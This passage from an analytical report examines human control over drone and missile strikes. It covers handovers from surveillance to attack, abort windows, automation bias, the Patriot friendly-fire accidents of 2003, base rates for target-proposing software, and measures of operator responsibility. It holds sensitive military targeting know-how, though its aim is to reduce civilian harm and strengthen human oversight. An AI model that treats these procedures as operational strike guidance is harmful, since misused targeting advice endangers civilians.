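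Everyone who uses the relay should get a warning before it moves, and those who control weapons should acknowledge it. If the troops need 90 seconds to halt their vehicle and disarm it, a warning at the start of the turn comes 18 seconds too late. The software should warn them as soon as it proposes the move, even though the pilot may reject it.

### From watching to attacking

A commander can give an armed aircraft a new task during a flight. In Uruzgan, the Predator crew had been watching the vehicles for less than an hour when it began discussing whether to fire its remaining missile if the troops came under attack. The Kabul operation also started as surveillance, in that case of a compound.

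The change from surveillance to attack is easy to miss because the same crew is still watching the same truck. But attacking requires much more evidence than watching, so a label like "suspected weapons truck" that is good enough for surveillance is dangerous when used to choose targets. If one suspicious truck in ten carries weapons, it may be worth following all ten, but attacking them all would mean hitting nine civilian trucks.

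The crew should therefore treat the change as a handover, as if it were giving the truck to strangers:

1. The pilot says aloud that somebody has proposed an attack and that the watching task is over. The missiles stay disarmed.
2. The analyst states each label again, with its uncertainty, its age and the evidence against it.
3. Someone who did not make those labels checks the video and widens the view to look for civilians.
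4. The commander makes a new decision about the attack. Permission to follow the truck doesn't count.

The obvious objection is that this takes time. McKenzie's forces feared that the Corolla could reach the airport in moments, and they fired two minutes after it stopped. But they had suspected it of carrying explosives for at least an hour. They could have gone through most of these steps then, leaving only the check of the courtyard for the last two minutes. In Uruzgan there was even more time, since the convoy was driving away. If an attack really can't wait, the commander may have to shorten the procedure, but should know which step is missing. (A target that nobody planned for needs further checks.)

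### Two more entries for the patrol

| Field | Watching the road | Relaying for the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Observe and report vehicles, until somebody proposes an attack | Pass on commands, video and voice, until every user has signed off |
| Person who decides | The sensor operator for the camera; the analyst on shift for labels | The pilot, if all users stay connected; otherwise the commander |
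| Information needed | Live video, time since the last clear view, and any evidence against the label | Where the relay works, who is using it, and which users control weapons |
| Time available | No deadline; "unknown" is an acceptable label | Two minutes to answer a proposed move; users need 90 seconds to disarm |
| What the machine may do alone | Track a vehicle and suggest labels to the crew | Circle where all users stay connected; turn briefly to avoid a collision; sort traffic by priority |
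| How to intervene | Take the camera by hand; withdraw a label and notify everyone who received it | Cancel the move; any user can ask the pilot to wait |
| Default behaviour | Keep recording, but send out no new labels | Warn all users, then go to an approved holding point, if possible one where the relay still works |
| Record kept | Video, each label and its owner, disagreements, corrections and times | Moves, warnings, acknowledgements and gaps in coverage |

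The relay aircraft's default response to losing its own satellite link matters because its relay radio can still work after that link fails. If planners choose the holding point only for weather and airspace, a fault in one link will cut several others.

The two tasks can also conflict. Ten hours into the flight, the suspicious truck turns west, and keeping it in view would take the aircraft beyond the ridge's 24-kilometre limit. The sensor operator wants to follow it, but the troops still have an armed vehicle in the valley. Under these entries, the pilot can't simply follow the truck. The commander can let it go, send another aircraft, or have the troops disarm their vehicle before the pilot follows.

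## What must a person decide before a weapon is released?

Other people make most of the decisions in an attack before the pilot presses the release button. The six-step kill chain groups nearly all of these decisions under "target" and "engage", so it's hard to see who makes each one and how much a machine could take over. On the invented patrol, there are seven decisions between suspecting the truck and destroying it.

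| Decision | Who takes it on the patrol | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | The commander, relying on the analyst and the crew | Find and follow vehicles, suggest labels | Decide that this truck is the one to attack |
| Judge civilian harm | The commander, after legal advice | Estimate the blast area, compare warheads | Decide whether the harm would be excessive |
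| Authorise the attack | The commander | Check the order for expired times and forbidden zones | Give permission |
| Arm the missile | The pilot | Run checks, disarm at any time | Arm it |
| Release it | The pilot | Block a release outside the limits, time it within them | Agree to this release |
| Guide it | The sensor operator | Hold the laser on the truck | Notice if the laser is on something else |
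| Abort | Anyone involved before release; the sensor operator afterwards | Warn of movement near the truck | Choose where the missile goes instead |

### What can a machine take over?

A commander can leave much of the search for targets to software and still choose the target. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so a program can pick out forty trucks and list the most likely target first, as long as a person decides which one to attack.

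A useful test for the later steps is whether the machine's choice could change what the missile hits. In guidance it could, because tracking software follows a patch of the image, and if the truck passes a similar one, the software may start following the wrong truck. The sensor operator has to watch for this even if the software holds the laser steadier than a person could.

The pilot can safely leave the timing of a shot to software only if the permission also limits where the weapon may strike. If software delays the shot by 20 seconds, the target is still the same truck, but at 60 kilometres an hour it will have moved 330 metres, perhaps as far as the first houses of a village.

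Only part of judging civilian harm can be calculated. American planners ask whether they can identify the target with reasonable certainty, who else is within the weapon's reach, whether another weapon or method would spare those people, how many the attack would still hurt, and whether that number is excessive. Software can draw the blast area of each warhead around the truck and show that a missile approaching from the village side will land in a field if it overshoots. The commander has to judge how much civilian harm is justified to destroy the weapons on the truck, because software can't calculate that. The estimates also leave out missiles that malfunction and people who turn up unexpectedly, so civilians may be hurt even when the forecast is no casualties.

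Permission to fire must be worded precisely, so American controllers who direct air strikes near troops use fixed phrases. "Continue" lets an aircraft carry on with its approach but not fire. "Cleared hot" permits a release at a specific target on that pass, while "cleared to engage" permits several attacks within limits that the controller has set. Controllers say "cleared" only when they want a weapon to leave the aircraft. "Cleared to engage" gives a crew the most freedom, and Article 36 would object to it if each attack needed a new assessment of the surroundings.

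Arming has to remain separate from firing. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US Navy, describes a Patriot accident in 2003 in which the two merged. The air defence system misidentified a Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into "operate" mode without checking the available information about the track, intending only to ready them, but a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Disarming is much safer to automate, because a missile that disarms by mistake attacks nobody, though it may leave troops without support.

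### Four weapons at the moment of release

How much the pilot has to settle beforehand depends on the weapon. The comparison below assumes that everything works.

| Weapon | What the person knows at release | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided missile steered by the crew | Which vehicle the laser is on, from nearly live video | The point of impact, for part of the flight |
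| Missile that locks on before launch | Which object the seeker has locked on to | Usually nothing |
| Missile that locks on after launch | Where the target was, and what the seeker will look for | Nothing, unless the missile sends back pictures |
| Loitering munition with operator approval | At launch, the search area; at approval, what its camera shows | Before approval, whether it attacks at all; afterwards, perhaps whether it completes the dive |

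The laser-guided missile gives the crew the most control when the target is moving, but they must keep the laser on the target until impact. Cloud or smoke can block the laser. Switching it off is a poor way to abort, because the missile then has nothing to steer by and nobody can predict where it will land.

With a missile that locks on before launch, the crew can check that the seeker has the right target, such as a truck, before giving up control at release. If the seeker has instead locked on to a warm generator beside the road, the pilot can see the mistake and hold fire. After launch, the remaining risks are that the seeker loses the truck or that somebody walks up to it.

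A missile that locks on after launch has not yet detected its target when it leaves the aircraft. Whether it still counts as semi-autonomous depends on what besides the target is likely to be in its "acquisition basket", the Department of Defense's term for the area its seeker covers when it switches on.

The risk that the seeker will find a truck nobody selected depends on the size of the basket and the density of traffic. Suppose the seeker switches on 20 seconds after launch. The selected truck may have kept going at 60 kilometres an hour, stopped or turned round, so it could be anywhere on 670 metres of road. If other trucks are scattered at random, on average one every two kilometres, the expected number on that stretch is about 0.33. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.33), or about 28 percent. With one truck every 50 kilometres, the chance falls to just over 1 percent. The same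 missile can therefore be semi-autonomous on a desert road but hard to defend as such on a busy one, even though the pilot does the same thing in both cases.

Some missiles of this kind send back their seeker's picture so that an operator can confirm or reject the target the seeker has found. The operator can therefore decide on the target after launch, when the information is better.

When a loitering munition needs an operator's approval to attack, people may launch it without a particular target in mind and make the important decision once its camera has found something. Just Security reports that operators largely flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. Because approval is the real release, the commander has to check for civilians at that point, however thorough the check before launch was. The operator may also be under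 pressure that a Reaper crew doesn't face. If nobody can recover the munition and its battery has three minutes left, refusing a doubtful target means losing the weapon.

### The abort window

The abort window is the time after release when a person can still stop or divert a weapon. For planning, the most useful measure is the latest moment at which an event on the ground can still lead someone to do so.

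Suppose the patrol's missile flies for 30 seconds. A signal takes 2 seconds to go from the aircraft to the crew and back, once video compression and network delays are included. The sensor operator needs 8 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, and moving the missile clear of the target takes 5 seconds. The window is

30 − 2 − 8 − 5 = 15 seconds.

If a child runs into the road 15 seconds after release, the picture reaches the crew at second 16. The sensor operator decides by second 24, the command reaches the aircraft at second 25, and the missile is clear at second 30, just as it lands. If the child appears a second later, the missile can't get clear in time. The sensor operator can still divert the missile until second 24, but only in response to something that happened by second 15.

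The operator cannot abort the strike in the last 15 seconds, however long the missile flies. A 40-second flight therefore leaves a 25-second window to abort, and a 15-second flight leaves none. On these figures, a loitering munition that dives for 10 seconds also leaves no window, even with an instant link, because the operator's response and the diversion together take 13 seconds. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise an abort function that would be useless in such a dive.

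The human's 8 seconds are the easiest part to change. If the sensor operator has to ask the commander first and this takes 20 seconds in all, the window shrinks to 3 seconds. If the crew has agreed beforehand that anyone on foot near the truck means an immediate diversion, 4 seconds may be enough, and the window grows to 19. American forces require such an agreement. Before launch, the commander approves a diversion point and the circumstances for using it, and the crew may not divert a missile without that approval. The diversion point has to be an empty area, such as a field, because the missile will still explode.

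Suppose a school bus is coming the other way at 60 kilometres an hour and will pass the truck at the moment of impact. The two vehicles approach each other at 33 metres a second, so they are still 500 metres apart when the window closes. The patrol's camera is zoomed in on the truck and shows only 50 metres on either side of it, so the bus doesn't enter the picture until a second and a half before impact.

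To see something on the road ahead in time to abort, the crew would need a view a kilometre wide, in which the truck would be a tenth of the size on the screen and much harder to guide a missile to. A second camera would solve this, but the patrol has only one. The crew therefore has to check the road ahead before release, because during the abort window they can respond only to things that happen close to the truck, such as a child climbing out of the cab.

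American forces treat diverting a missile in flight as a last resort, partly because most such flights last less than 30 seconds and the new point of impact may endanger somebody else. They also discourage staff from presenting diversion to commanders as a way of reducing civilian harm. That seems right, because the option to abort increases the danger if it leads a commander to approve a risky attack.

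### Is the pilot only a small part of it?

Merel Ekelhof argues in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post, that the pilot and sensor operator do not have the final say on everything. The post draws partly on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and gives her views rather than the ICRC's. She describes an F-16 pilot whose task is to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended choice of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

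The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself by satellite navigation. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment. Nobody would call this aircraft autonomous, but its pilot might fail many tests of meaningful human control. Ekelhof concludes that many people exercise control at different stages, that the armed force as a whole should have meaningful control, and that asking whether the operator has it may be the wrong question.

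CNA comes to a similar conclusion from casualty data. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw figures on a ridge with what looked like a weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers killed one and wounded four.

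From 2009, the NATO-led force moved some of the work to earlier stages. It studied normal daily life in an area, and it placed snipers in advance so that units would need bombs and artillery less. Civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions. The force changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how much each one helped, but it makes sense that people judge better when they have more time to think.

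This is a convincing description of how armed forces work, but if control is spread over enough people, it may be that nobody has it. Just Security lists an "accountability gap" and the off-loading of moral responsibility for killing among the dangers of autonomous weapons. A long chain of people can produce both even when the weapon is not autonomous.

CNA also describes an accident near Basra in March 2003, when two American pilots spotted a convoy with something orange on the vehicles. Orange panels were a sign of friendly forces, so the pilots asked their controller, who replied that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided that the orange objects must be rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. They had noticed the crucial evidence and were right to report their doubt. But the controller trusted the map, the pilots trusted the controller, and nobody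 was responsible for finding out what the orange objects were.

More links in the chain can even make things worse. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, and attributes the difference partly to complex command structures and poor exchange of information. The figure comes from one period of one war, but the explanation fits what happened in Uruzgan, where the analysts who had seen children couldn't talk directly to the troops who decided on the attack. The helicopter pilots, at the end of the chain, noticed what everyone before them had missed or played down, but only after the first missiles had hit. They stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in the bright colours that Afghan women often wear.

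The chain can also be too long. *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS* describes a strike, based on a real one in the campaign against Islamic State, in which an aircrew found an enemy convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. Staff on the ground hundreds of kilometres away still controlled the attack closely by satellite radio. Brady, the American major who wrote the paper, thinks this misapplied procedures meant for protecting nearby troops. He has a point about friendly fire, but the convoy's distance from friendly troops doesn't establish who is in it. It would be reasonable here to drop the controls that protect troops but keep a second opinion on the target.

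How much the last person must decide depends mostly on how fast the facts change. A military compound doesn't move, so the F-16 pilot can reasonably rely on other people's work, though civilians may have moved in since anyone last looked. The truck's cargo, passengers and surroundings can change within a minute, and the crew may be the only people watching. Earlier decisions can narrow what the crew has to judge about such a target, but they can't replace the crew's judgment.

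Someone must also assess all the information together. In American practice, the ground commander remains responsible for an attack in support of ground troops, provided the aircrew has passed on everything relevant and is aiming at the right target. This works only if the commander hears about contrary evidence, so an armed force should also require that any unexplained contradiction stops the attack. Such a rule could also delay a justified attack. The pilots near Basra hurried because the convoy was approaching a village and they wanted to spare the people there. If the convoy had been Iraqi, waiting could have put civilians in danger.

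### The patrol's entry for releasing a missile

The entry below assumes that the crew has completed the handover from watching to attacking.

| Field | Entry for weapon release |
|---|---|
| Task | Attack one specified truck with one missile, from the commander's authorisation to impact |
| Person who decides | The commander on the attack; the pilot on release; the sensor operator on diversion, without having to ask |
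| Information needed | An unbroken view of the truck since the last check of its identity; a wide view of the road ahead, no more than ten seconds old; any unexplained evidence; an approved diversion point |
| Time available | Ten minutes from authorisation, and only on the approved three kilometres of road; after release, 15 seconds for new facts |
| What the machine may do alone | Hold the laser on the truck; block a release outside the limits; disarm the missile |
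| How to intervene | Before release, anyone on the crew's radio channel can say "abort"; afterwards, the sensor operator moves the laser to the diversion point |
| Default behaviour | No release without the pilot's action; disarm when the authorisation expires or the link drops |
| Record kept | Video, the civilian harm estimate, doubts and answers, names, and the times of authorisation, arming, release and any abort |

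The default behaviour covers a missile still on its rail. A missile already in flight when the link drops needs separate instructions, because the sensor operator can no longer move the laser.

The wide view has to cover about 1.3 kilometres of road ahead of the truck, because that is how much the distance between the truck and an oncoming bus shrinks from ten seconds before release until impact. If a bend or a hill prevents the sensor operator from seeing that far, the pilot should wait for a straighter stretch, even if the authorisation might run out.

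The patrol carries two missiles, and this entry covers only one. If the first misses, the commander has to authorise the second separately, because by then the driver may have fled and people from the nearest village may be running towards the smoke to help.

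## Does approving a machine's proposal amount to control?

The rules for releasing a missile require the pilot to press the button, but they can't ensure that the pilot thinks first. Suppose the fictional patrol aircraft gets new software that searches the video for weapons carriers and proposes them to the crew one at a time. Nothing happens until a person approves, so most people would say there is a human in the loop. Whether that person controls anything depends on how often they would notice a bad proposal.

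### Following wrong advice, and missing what the machine misses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the machine gave no alert. A pilot who attacks a bread van because the software labelled it a weapons carrier makes an error of commission. A crew makes an error of omission if it never looks for people on foot because the software detects only vehicles.

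For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator that required them to watch several gauges while doing other tasks. Half the students also had a computer aid that alerted them to problems and recommended responses. They were told that the gauges were always right but that the aid was occasionally wrong. When the aid missed a problem, these students responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

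The participants were students with nothing at stake, using an old, simple aid, so the percentages don't carry over to a military crew. But many of them didn't use the correct information even though it was on the screen the whole time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

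People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology. That's plausible, but about half the advice was right, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

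A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), deals with this problem by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 18 and 8 percent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

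Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training may explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the test three years earlier.

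Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably makes people look better than they would on the patrol. The patrol's crew sees the software's label first and may never form an opinion of its own. The experiment also couldn't measure omissions, because participants never had a chance to correct something the adviser failed to mention.

### The Patriot in 2003

The best documented wartime failures of this kind involve the Patriot air defence system. Its software classifies airborne objects by how they fly and shows each one as a symbol on a screen. In automatic mode, once an operator has made the system ready, it can fire unless somebody stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

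Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

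The Patriot crew had checked, but their checks couldn't reveal the mistake. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Tornado's identification system had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted type of query because it didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it lacked a wider picture of the air traffic and could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software also defined an anti-radiation missile very broadly, covering models from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent fitted the definition.

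The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley's study for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but the difference matters because in a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, whereas ten seconds would barely have been enough to read the screen.

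The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, since the system was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews, in the Ministry of Defence's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

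On 2 April, a Patriot operator meant only to ready the launchers, but the system destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identifies the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement added little assurance if they were all looking at the same kind of symbol from the same kind of software.

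American investigators traced the problem to well before the war. Hawley writes that earlier tests had shown the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never included this information. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills".

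The Patriot system did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. A heavy missile attack might leave time only for automatic fire. But the board considered the largely automatic procedures poorly suited to a war with so few enemy missiles and so many friendly aircraft, and called for more control by operators.

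Of the five working conditions for meaningful control, the people who fired on the Tornado had the power to refuse and perhaps enough time. They lacked good information about the aircraft and an understanding of how the software could fail. Their approval was therefore a real human decision, but it relied mostly on information from the machine.

### From active control to supervision

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined accidents involving four of them. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, which left them with roles that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

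A supervisor may have so little to do for hours that attention drifts, and then have too much to do within seconds. Supervising also takes away practice at the task itself, and somebody who no longer classifies aircraft will find it hard to judge whether a machine has classified one correctly. The US Army nevertheless reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews as its confidence in the automatic mode grew. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

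Bode and Watts chose accidents for their case studies, so they can't show how often supervision works. When a crew stops a mistaken launch, the only record may be in a classified log. Their stronger claim is that states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without debating it, and that diplomats may then write the same low standard into a treaty. That's a reasonable worry, because governments often cite air defence as an example of acceptable autonomy.

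People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from their Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Operators need to know when software is likely to be wrong, because simply telling them to be suspicious of it would replace one kind of accident with another.

### Why most proposals can be wrong

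Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the targets it proposes. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles on the patrol, of which 20 carry weapons. It correctly flags 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Carrying weapons | Not carrying weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes the vehicle | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Software doesn't propose it | 1 | 931 | 932 |
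| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software is right about 950 of the 1,000 vehicles, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. But only 19 of its 68 proposals, or 28 percent, are correct. A crew that approves every proposal attacks 49 civilian vehicles. The software also misses one weapons carrier, and the crew will probably miss it too if they look only at the vehicles it flagged.

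The result depends heavily on how common targets are. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles carried weapons, the same software would make 190 correct proposals and 40 wrong ones, so 83 percent would be right. A crew that learned to trust the software on a supply route behind enemy lines would be badly mistaken to trust it as much on a village road, where targets are rarer. The crew needs to know both the software's error rates and roughly how common targets are in the area.

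The Patriot crews faced a much more lopsided ratio. The Defense Science Board counts some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. If the system had misread one flight in 10,000, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft. Several batteries could observe the same flight, which created more opportunities for error. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

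### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Checking proposals takes time, and armed forces would like each operator to supervise several vehicles. Robotics researchers estimate the maximum number with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. If each aircraft can manage for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can handle six aircraft, attending to the other five while the first flies by itself.

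This estimate assumes that all the vehicles are alike, the two times never change, and requests arrive one at a time. It also assumes that the operator switches between vehicles instantly and never gets tired. At the maximum, the operator is busy every second. If two of the six aircraft find a suspicious truck at the same moment, one has to wait.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to their estimates of how many unmanned vehicles one person could manage. The estimates fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators took time to notice that a vehicle needed their attention.

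A more basic problem is that careless approval raises fan-out. If the operator stops checking the video and approves every proposal after ten seconds, interaction time falls from 60 seconds to 10, and fan-out rises from 6 to 31. If a proper check takes two minutes, fan-out is 3.5, so the operator can manage only three aircraft. Anyone who quotes a number of vehicles per operator should therefore also say how well the operator checked the proposals.

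The acceptable neglect time also depends on the task. An aircraft circling over an empty road may need no attention for five minutes. While a missile is in flight, the sensor operator can't look away, because someone has to notice a child on the road within the abort window. Neglect time is then zero, so fan-out is one. A supervisor of six aircraft would have to hand over the other five before attacking with one of them.

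### Measuring the operator's own contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the person by asking how well somebody could predict the operator's action from the software's output alone. The operator's contribution ranges from nothing, if the prediction would always be right, to the whole of the action, if the output is no help in predicting it.

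To measure this, they use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is one bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. Let Y be the software's classification of a vehicle and X the operator's decision to attack or not. The operator's share of responsibility is then

H(X given Y) / H(X),

the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the classification is known, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. The share runs from 0 to 1.

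Suppose an operator receives the 68 proposals above, approves exactly the 19 correct ones and attacks nothing else. The chance of approval is 19/68, or 28 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.855 bits. This uncertainty exists only for the 6.8 percent of vehicles that the software proposes, so the average over all vehicles is 0.068 × 0.855 = 0.058 bits. The operator attacks 1.9 percent of all vehicles, which gives an entropy of 0.136 bits. The operator's share is therefore 0.058/0.136, or about 43 percent.

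| What the operator does with the 68 proposals | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 0% |
| Approves nine out of ten, chosen at random | 10% |
| Approves the 19 correct ones | 43% |
| Approves 19 chosen at random | 43% |

The measure identifies an operator who approves everything, but it gives the same score to an operator who judges every vehicle correctly and to one who picks 19 vehicles at random and would attack about 14 civilian vehicles. A high share shows that the operator made a difference, possibly for the worse.

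Douer and Meyer partly avoid this difficulty by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the software is and makes the best use of all available information. Under that assumption, the operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator can tell targets from other objects compared with the software. If the software is more than twice as good by a standard measure of detection, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. If both are equally good, it is between 40 and 60 percent when they are very accurate, and between 60 and 80 percent when they are not. The share also rises if the operator's priorities differ from the designers', for example if the operator cares more about avoiding civilian deaths, because the operator then has a reason to overrule good software.

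They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that the person may be blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. The warning is justified, but a person with only a small share of the influence can still be useful. An operator who stops one attack in a thousand will score close to zero, even if that attack would have killed a family.

The model also ignores time. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who must veto an attack to stop it, though doing nothing prevents the attack only in the first case. It also assumes that the human and the software use independent information, but on the patrol both use the same video. Douer and Meyer present the model as a first step. It is probably best used to compare two designs for the same task, or to warn planners that an approval step has become a formality.

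### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some evidence supports training, but less than its popularity suggests. The West Point results are consistent with an effect of training, and Patriot crews clearly had too little of the right kind. Hawley recommended teaching operators to understand the system and handle surprises instead of repeating drills. Yet when the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. A course on automation bias won't help much if crews spend the rest of the year practising fast approval.

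A slower pace would probably have saved the Tornado, and it does little harm when the target is a truck that a crew can follow for another hour. It is much harder to justify against a ballistic missile. Armed forces are mostly speeding up. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war with Iran, the US military's Maven targeting software gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target more carefully, but they could also use it to attack more targets.

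Displaying contrary evidence may not solve the problem, since the gauges in Skitka's experiment already did so and many students followed the aid anyway. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while designs that make people verify the output for themselves work best. On the patrol, the software could hide its label until the analyst has described the vehicle, and then show both. The analyst would have to examine every proposed vehicle carefully, so the crew would review fewer.

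Independent checks offer the largest gain in theory. Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates examines the 68 proposals using a different sensor, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would confirm about 18 of the 19 weapons carriers and only two or three of the 49 other vehicles, raising the proportion of correct proposals from 28 to 88 percent. If it used the same video and made the same mistakes, it would confirm all 49 of the other vehicles. The F/A-18 case shows how easily several apparent checks can fail together.

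Such checks can also make a weapon useless. After the 2003 accidents, Patriot crews needed Air Force authorisation before each engagement. According to Hawley's later account, quoted by Bode and Watts, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. An attack on a truck usually leaves enough time for a second opinion, so the best choice for the patrol is to require an independent check and have the analyst look before seeing the label.

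An armed force can test whether its crews actually check a machine's proposals by planting wrong ones in exercises and counting how many the crews reject. The exercises must also include correct proposals, or a crew could pass by rejecting everything. Thirty planted errors would be only a modest start, because a crew that caught all thirty might still miss as many as one in ten in the long run.

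## Who decides about a target nobody planned for?

Checking a proposal takes time, and crews often have the least time when an unplanned target appears. Soldiers call this a target of opportunity. The 2007 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, a targeting manual from the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the term for targets handled by "dynamic targeting", meaning attacks outside the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an enemy leader leaving a compound.

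Air Force planners usually work 72 to 96 hours ahead, and dynamic targeting covers any target that isn't on the day's list. The person operating the weapon normally already has authority to engage a planned target, but someone still has to approve an attack on an unplanned one.

### Three kinds of surprise

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* applies dynamic targeting to approved targets that nobody selected in time, targets that staff have only partly studied, and unexpected targets. Sorting unplanned targets by what is new about them helps show what a person still has to judge.

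- **A known target in a new place.** The commander approved an attack on a truck on an empty road, and the truck is now parked beside a market. NATO's standard for positive identification has two parts, function and location. Here the location has changed, and the earlier judgment about function holds only if the crew kept the truck in view and nobody has unloaded it.
- **A new target of an approved type.** The commander has approved attacks on a certain model of air defence radar, and the crew finds one that isn't on any list. Nobody has considered what destroying this radar would achieve or who lives next to it.
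- **Something of an unexpected kind.** The crew sees a lorry with a tall folding mast. It could be jamming radios, or it could belong to a telephone company. Nobody has decided whether such vehicles are targets at all.

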